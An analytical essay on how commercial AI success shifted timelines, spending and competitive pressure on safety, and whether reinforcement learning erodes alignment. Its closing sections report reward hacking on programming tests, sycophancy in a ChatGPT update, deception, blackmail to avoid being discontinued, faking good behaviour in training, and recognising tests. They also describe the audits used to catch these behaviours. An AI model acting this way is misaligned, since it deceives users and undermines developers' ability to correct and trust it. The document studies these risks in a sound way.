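AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked researchers when machines working without help will do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a higher bar than AGI. In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. In the summer of 2022, after six years of rapid progress, the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that it had moved to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. Nearly all of the shortening came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

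Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, had shortened their timelines before ChatGPT was released. One Metaculus question asks when a single system will be "weakly general", which means passing a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The median forecast fell from the early 2040s at the beginning of 2022 to around 2028 by that summer, after Google published PaLM and DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. The forecast moved a few years earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, but by July 2026 it had moved later again, to August 2028.

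Forecasters shortened their timelines on this question by about 14 years before ChatGPT was released, and they have since reversed most of the shortening that followed it. People who followed AI research closely already knew that language models were improving, but most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed apparently realized it only after seeing a chatbot, even though many of them worked in the field.

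Forecasts on a harder Metaculus question, which also requires the system to assemble a model car, have changed little during the investment boom. The median forecast was around 2033 in March 2023, around 2031 in early 2025, and October 2032 in July 2026. Forecasters either expected the investment or did not think it would make much difference.

Other groups expect AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert on its panel expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, in 2047.

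The wording of a question can change a forecast more than years of news do. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when every human occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than when it asked about every task. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so differences between the groups can hardly explain the gap. The 13-year shift after ChatGPT is large, but it's hard to treat as a measurement when the wording shifts the date by five times as much.

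The spending figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on AI timelines that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Suppose again that the speed of progress is proportional to investment raised to the power 0.4. In 2026 the four technology firms planned to spend about 1.5 times what their earlier trend would have given. That would make progress about 17% faster that year and bring AGI two months closer. But without AI products to sell, the firms' capital spending might have grown by only 15% a year after 2020. In that case, they would be spending over three times as much as they otherwise would have, and the extra spending that year would bring AGI seven months closer.

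Capital spending is a poor stand-in for research, since many of the new computers serve customers, and the power of 0.4 is only an assumption. Still, the calculation suggests that the commercial success of language models as a whole shifted AI timelines by months for each year of the boom, far more than Christiano's one to four weeks for the launch. This estimate depends more on assumptions about what would have happened without saleable AI than on the data.

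### When spending can no longer keep rising

Capital spending at the five largest builders of data centres has risen by 70% a year since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Spending cannot grow at this rate for long, because $730 billion growing by 70% a year would pass $10 trillion in five years, about a third of what the United States economy now produces in a year.

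In the first nine months of 2026, the five firms' capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations for the first time since 2011. They spent $556.9 billion and made up the difference from reserves, borrowing and share sales. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could exceed cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027.

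Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in one day in late October, after they published their results. According to S&P Global (2026), such investment cycles usually turn when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Analysts nevertheless expected the five largest firms to account for 52% of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies by 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

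Companies can run short of chips and buildings before they run short of money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it has. New power stations and grid connections take years to build, and a company cannot speed this up much by paying more.

The leading laboratories have so far increased their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this has to end. If a laboratory has 10% of the world's AI computing power and quadruples its own each year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share reaches half in about three and a half years. Soon afterwards, it can grow only as fast as the total.

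According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow by a factor of a little under 3 each year instead of 4.8.

How much the early spending mattered depends on whether growth in spending later slows. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times as much training compute as today's best model. If training compute grows fivefold each year, developers reach that level in a little over four years. If budgets instead stop growing after two years, developers will have increased compute 25-fold and will still need a further 40-fold increase. With chip prices halving every two years, that takes almost 11 more years.

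If developers had only tripled training compute each year, they would have reached the same budget limit about 16 months later. From then on, they could have afforded the same training runs as in the faster case. On these assumptions, the boom brings AGI closer only if AGI comes before spending reaches its limit. If AGI comes later, it arrives on the same date in both cases, and the early spending mostly brings powerful but less capable systems sooner.

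This conclusion weakens if early spending leads to discoveries that would otherwise have come later, or if sales raise the limit. Sales have already raised it, since nobody would have lent technology firms hundreds of billions of dollars for AI in 2021. How much further it can rise depends on customer demand. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew by less than half in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. However, a single quarter is weak evidence, and a shortage of computers could also have slowed growth.

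Anthropic was still raising money in November. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share sale that would bring the company $56–63 billion before fees, about as much as the four large technology firms were spending each month. If investors lose patience, the data centres they have paid for will remain, and laboratories may be able to rent them cheaply. A financial crash would slow construction of new capacity but would not undo the acceleration the boom had already caused.

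## Whether competition made developers less careful

Critics of the chatbot boom doubt that companies still test each model as thoroughly as before, although companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI without testing less. The critics argue that each company now takes less care because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Researchers modelled such races years before anybody sold a chatbot, and since 2023 there has been a public record of what companies did. The record has gaps, and much of it comes from unhappy employees or the companies themselves.

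### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

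A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Recklessness helps more when μ is small, because the teams are nearly equal and cutting precautions can decide the race. When μ is large, the abler team usually wins anyway. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

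If two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1 both start at a safety level of s = 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises this chance to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams have reason to keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from another such cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete precautions.

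With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), capped at 1. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to the example and some variations on it.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
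| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this example because each has a smaller chance of winning and so bears less of the risk that its own shortcuts add. Less hostility makes the race safer because teams mind losing less. Information about the teams' positions usually raises the risk. A fully hostile leader that knows it is 0.1 ahead takes precautions of only 0.1, since anything more would let the second team overtake it. Teams that know nothing about their positions cannot react to a close race.

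At low hostility, however, a race can be safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own (third row). Extra teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technologies in which taking risks brings little advantage. Language models partly fit, since a company without enough chips cannot make up for the shortage by skipping tests. But several companies now have enough chips and release similar models within months of one another, so a few weeks of testing can change which company releases first.

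The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states to develop a dangerous military technology. A state that leads by d, after subtracting what it gives up for safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where this e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10.

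This change reverses part of the earlier result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The commercial race in chatbots does not look very decisive, because customers can switch and the leader has changed many times. The last step to AGI might be more decisive, and a company that expects this may behave as if m were already high.

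### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

Large technology companies were cautious about chatbots before ChatGPT, for mixed reasons. Google considered Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release. Meta released Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it boring "because it was made safe". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a republished Washington Post report that quotes him, says some people at Google blamed fear of bad publicity for keeping its best technology off the market. Companies remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into racist statements in 2016. If companies became less afraid of this kind of embarrassment, they did not necessarily become less careful about dangerous AI.

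Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, Meta employees were circulating memos urging faster approval of AI products, and Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms. In February, Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." These remarks and proposals show that the companies were hurrying, but not that anyone skipped a precaution.

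Better evidence comes from *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today. After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer told the executives who reviewed new technology that releasing AI was the company's priority, and asked them to fast-track projects. In March, two reviewers recommended blocking Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their group's leader, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process.

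Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, and that she had added further risks to the document. According to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, she made the decision with a group of senior leaders, who thought a limited launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers was appropriate. Google offered Bard to only some users at first. Even so, managers overrode a safety assessment while the company was hurrying to respond to a competitor, which is close to what critics mean by a race.

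Microsoft's case is less clear. Sam Schillace, one of its technology executives, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. He believed that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, even if it led by only weeks. In the same month, Microsoft laid off what remained of one of its largest technology ethics teams, though it said hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics. But it had started breaking up the team in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Nadella had pushed every product team to adopt AI since the summer, when he saw OpenAI's newest model. Microsoft was already hurrying because of what language models could do for its products, before ChatGPT showed how popular they would be.

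Google, too, had resisted internal criticism before it had to compete with ChatGPT. In 2020 it blocked a paper on the harms of large language models by its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and both soon lost their jobs. Gebru told The Washington Post that people at Google who warned of harms had never had much power. If she is right, ChatGPT had more effect on which products Google released than on how much influence its internal critics had.

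These disputes were mainly about false statements, offensive language and users who might become too attached to a chatbot. Nobody at Google thought Bard would escape human control. The episode matters for alignment because managers under similar pressure may one day have to act on a warning about a much more capable system.

### Anthropic's decision not to release Claude

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 podcast interview quoted by NDTV that the company feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

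Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is better evidence of caution than a statement of principle, because it was expensive. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, and quotes Amodei as saying that he suspected it was right but that this was not "totally clear-cut". It didn't prevent the race, and may not even have hidden what Claude could do. One forum commenter gave a 30% probability to the theory that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely in response. That is only a guess, but it would help to explain why OpenAI was afraid of being upstaged.

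Several people who talked to Anthropic in its early years came away thinking that it would stay slightly behind the leaders. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and presented it as an advance on competing models, some of these people felt that it had abandoned its policy. Their recollections come from private conversations, so it is hard to say how firm the policy was. Releasing a leading model doesn't mean testing it less, so the episode is evidence about speed rather than care. It shows how hard it was for even a company worried about speeding up the race to stay behind while it needed customers and investors.

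### Products, tests and a clause about rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to align superintelligence, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

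Leike's statement carries weight because he had been among the most optimistic people in the field and knew how OpenAI divided its resources, but it is one side of a dispute within a company. He blamed products and did not mention rivals. A company without competitors could make the same choice if products earned money and safety research did not. His account is therefore better evidence that commercial success drew resources away from safety than that competition did.

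The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in new models, down from months. It attributed the change to competition with other developers. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Less time can be enough for a model that differs little from the last one, and a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight. But automation helps least with abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and the two-month delay with GPT-4 suggests that such abilities exist.

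In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception.

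The clause closely resembles the race model, because it lets a company's level of safety depend on its rivals'. A reasonable argument for it is that one company's strict safeguards protect people very little if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But companies release new models all the time, and each can blame another for lowering the standard. The clause changed what OpenAI allowed itself to do, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had done it yet.

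### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more capable models if the safeguards for them were not ready. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that other companies had followed within a few months, and offered this as proof that one company could set an example. OpenAI did publish its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a policy the following May. Competition can apparently spread precautions as well as erode them, at least when companies give up little by adopting them.

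In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It replaced the old commitments with published safety plans and risk reports. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone loses customers and influence, while the danger from other companies' models continues.

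Heidy Khlaaf, an industry critic quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, saw the change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Someone who shares her second criticism might not much mind the loss of the pledge.

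For people who worry about AGI, this is the clearest written concession to competition on record, because the new condition explicitly depends on how far behind the rivals are. It is harder to say how much the change reduced safety. A pledge that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure offered little protection anyway. No leading company had a public policy of this kind in 2022, so Anthropic's promises in 2026, though weaker than in 2023, still went further than any leading company's before the boom.

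### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes put caution first even while competing. In the summer and autumn of 2026, they stopped training their best models several times after their agents had broken into or probed other organisations' systems.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, mentions a two-week training pause at OpenAI and new security controls after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause covered reinforcement learning for models OpenAI was preparing to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

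OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped an affected training run and announced a pause in other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) reports that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

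These decisions involved real sacrifices, which the simplest reading of the race models would not predict, but they are weaker evidence of caution than they appear. The early pauses lasted weeks and followed incidents that had already harmed or alarmed outsiders. A company whose agents attack other firms faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it has commercial reasons to stop. The decision about GPT-6.1 is more reassuring because it followed internal tests. But a system that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and no one has yet seen a company give up a model that customers would have liked because alignment researchers alone feared it.

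Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a possible explanation for both the race and the pauses. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader eventually stops and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

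*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simpler game in which racing and restraint can also both be stable. Each of two players must be either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. A player who switches to unsafe play earns 121.6 points unless a disaster occurs, and so gains by switching if the risk is below about 51%. If both are unsafe, each earns 68 points if they avoid disaster. A player who switches to safe play earns only 5.4 points, and so does not gain by switching alone until the risk exceeds 92%.

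Companies' estimates of the danger therefore matter a great deal. The 2026 incidents may have raised these estimates enough to make a pause attractive without making the companies any less competitive. But in the wide middle range, two companies that have fallen into unsafe habits may keep them even if the risk would have deterred them from starting.

### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the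 Frontier". The signatories urged the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down.

Critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect established companies and their profits. The companies that called for restraint did have the most to gain from rules that kept newcomers out. That doesn't prove they were insincere, because a leader who feared a race would welcome a rule that binds everybody, just as one who feared new competitors would.

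On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan built a model to test whether such an agreement slows a race.

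Gan considers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time, and each extra month reduces the accumulated risk. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if this reduction is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

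With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule delayed all three equally, none would gain or lose a lead, and the industry would accept a delay that reduced the risk by only 0.25%. In Gan's main scenario, the laboratories take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under a common rule.

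Commercial success also enters the formula through the size of the prize, and a larger prize makes each laboratory less willing to wait. If only a quarter of the industry's value went to the winner, and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 8.3% to 4.5%. The model leaves out the revenue a laboratory earns along the way. That revenue might reduce the pressure, since a company that already earns well from its current product has less need to gamble on the next one.

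Gan's figures describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. The contest for the prize therefore had to matter a lot. How much it matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when each laboratory already counts all the danger it creates eliminates only 39%.

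His conclusion about the accord depends less on these numbers. Audits leave the reward for arriving first unchanged, so the laboratories race as before. Audits can still help. If they made every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would race faster in response. A single laboratory that slows down achieves only part of what a common rule would, because its rivals do not slow down as much. This is roughly the argument for Anthropic's change of policy in February, and also for a binding rule.

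Outside evaluators could make it easier for firms to agree on a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest abilities, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* warns instead that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. The results differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react, while the teams in the earlier paper choose only once. Companies that train models for months and can change their plans look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

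By November there was little sign that the industry had scaled back its plans. The largest technology firms still planned record spending, and a long pause would be expensive for Anthropic because it owes payments for computers whether or not it uses them. METR's November assessment did not cover how Anthropic divides its computing power, so it left open whether the company was devoting more resources to safety.

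### Rivalries older than chatbots

Much of this competition began before any chatbot was worth paying for. Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk in May 2015 partly because he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. In a June 2019 email later made public in an antitrust case, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in machine learning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month.

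Commercial success could still be partly to blame for the rivalry in the 2019 email. ChatGPT's popularity cannot explain that rivalry, but the usefulness of language models inside other products helps explain it, since one of Scott's worries was how well Google's language technology completed people's sentences in Gmail. Usefulness explains the founding of OpenAI less well, because in 2015 the founders were thinking about who would control AGI and had nothing to sell.

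The rivalry between the United States and China also has older causes. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Vladimir Putin said in the same year that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. These decisions concerned military and economic power, and both countries would probably have pursued AI even without public demand for chatbots.

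Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said in a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the pressure on companies in early 2023 seemed to come from start-ups, although people had expected it to come from China. Google's decisions about Bard support her view. Chinese competition became more important to American companies later, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap reasoning model in January 2025. That model followed methods and products that American companies had already shown to be valuable, so the chatbot boom probably intensified an existing rivalry.

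*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the two countries would leave less time for alignment, divert money from safety research and make cooperation on it harder. It compares the danger to the Cold War, when some people considered losing to an enemy worse than risking nuclear war. Hostility, in the sense used in *Racing to the Precipice*, may be much higher between states than between companies. Google's owners, for example, would consider a catastrophe much worse than losing to OpenAI.

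Keeping a rival behind does not necessarily make such a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A state that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, waits. A hostile state that is close behind may cut corners to compensate, so the shared danger can fall if it catches up. Export controls could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on how far behind China is and how bad its government thinks losing would be.

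The United States and China took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026, when the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The announcement followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The channel can prevent misunderstandings without slowing AI development, and a company that asks the US government for a binding limit on the speed of development will still be told that China might not observe it.

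## Whether the alignment advantages survive the training that the money paid for

Sales affect what kind of model companies build as well as how carefully they test it. Most of the advantages on 307th's list, such as human concepts and readable reasoning, come from imitation. Since 2024, developers have added much more reinforcement learning, funded partly by customers and intended partly to make products they want. If this training destroys the advantages, commercial success has done harm beyond the lost time.

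### From imitating answers to finishing tasks

A chatbot can learn to explain why the sea is salty by imitating the many good explanations people have written. An agent asked to repair a program has to make it work, and imitation helps less with this because programmers publish their finished code but rarely record the failed attempts behind it. Developers therefore let the model make many attempts, check automatically which ones succeeded, and make the successful behaviour more likely.

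*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this training with pretraining followed by RLHF, where nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged. When the reward comes from a program's tests, a method that no person would approve of can get as much reward as a good one.

The connection with sales is fairly direct. Much of Anthropic's recent growth came from businesses that use Claude for software and office work, and these businesses have the most use for agents. Revenue also matters because RL on long tasks is expensive. Suppose a model attempts each of a million tasks 64 times. At 10 cents an attempt, this costs $6.4 million. If the tasks are longer and each attempt costs $5, the total is $320 million.

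Developers would probably have moved towards RL without any customers, though. OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train game-playing agents for years when they had little to sell, and Karnofsky guessed in 2023 that its share of training would grow. A laboratory that wants to build AGI can also use agents to run its own experiments. Customers more plausibly affected how much developers could spend on RL and which tasks they chose for it. Without sales, the shift might have come later and on a smaller scale, which would have given researchers more time to study models trained mostly by imitation.

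RL may also have been a safer way to gain ability than the alternatives. In a forum discussion, one participant preferred a weaker language model that reasons at length in words to a stronger one that reaches the same answer without writing out its reasoning, because people can inspect the written steps. The other replied that RL also makes the hidden computation behind each word more powerful and less predictable. Who is right depends largely on whether the written steps stay readable and accurate as training continues.

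### What outcome rewards reinforce

Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted, as OpenAI's boat-racing agent did in its lagoon. A programming model might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

Suppose a model cheats like this in 1% of its attempts at hard tasks, and that cheating passes the tests 90% of the time and honest work 10%. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of methods among its successful attempts, cheating rises to 8% of attempts after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. Real training is more complicated and developers can repair their tests, but rare cheating can quickly become common when honest work seldom succeeds.

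The model may still understand that its developers dislike cheating, since RL can change how a model behaves without erasing the human concepts it learned in pretraining. Leike conceded this possibility in 2023.

Outcome rewards could also end the short-sightedness that Leike valued in text prediction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing its alignment methods for weaknesses, argues this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). A model that could run a company would be worth a lot of money, so developers have a reason to train models on such tasks. This training would reward gaining resources and influence, because these help with almost any long-term aim. Enough of it could produce an agent that consistently pursues its own goals over long periods. Whatever its goals were, such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise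 developers would change them, so rewarding good behaviour would no longer correct the goals.

### How user approval made ChatGPT worse

Rewards based on human opinion can also go wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

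OpenAI explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.85 to 0.675. If another change raises their share to half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.7. Training then favours flattery, even though neither answer's score on either signal has changed.

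Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

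This episode counts against the argument that customers' preferences push AI towards good behaviour. Users' approval helped train the model to flatter them, and then helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. But users also helped expose the problem, and OpenAI was able to correct it within days because the flattery was obvious to people reading the answers.

### Early reasoning models and later audits

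The first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly enough to worry Leike, who wrote an internal memo about the danger in early 2025. He recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Most models of that generation were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, though Anthropic corrected most of this before release.

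By January 2026 he thought the memo had been too pessimistic, mainly because of results from automated audits. In an audit, researchers give one model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. That model uses the scenario to try to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third model judges the exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in these audits than the Claude models released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

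Developers were increasing RL during this period, so more RL does not inevitably make behaviour worse. The remedies were also fairly simple. To stop agents from committing harmful acts such as blackmail, Anthropic added examples of good behaviour, new situations for RL and synthetic data for training reward models. Leike reports that such acts fell to nearly zero in Anthropic's audits with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

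Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. They cover only situations that researchers think to include, and the judge may miss subtle faults. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Anthropic found and removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. The finished model recognised tests less often and behaved better, so Leike thinks test recognition explains little of the improvement. He says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

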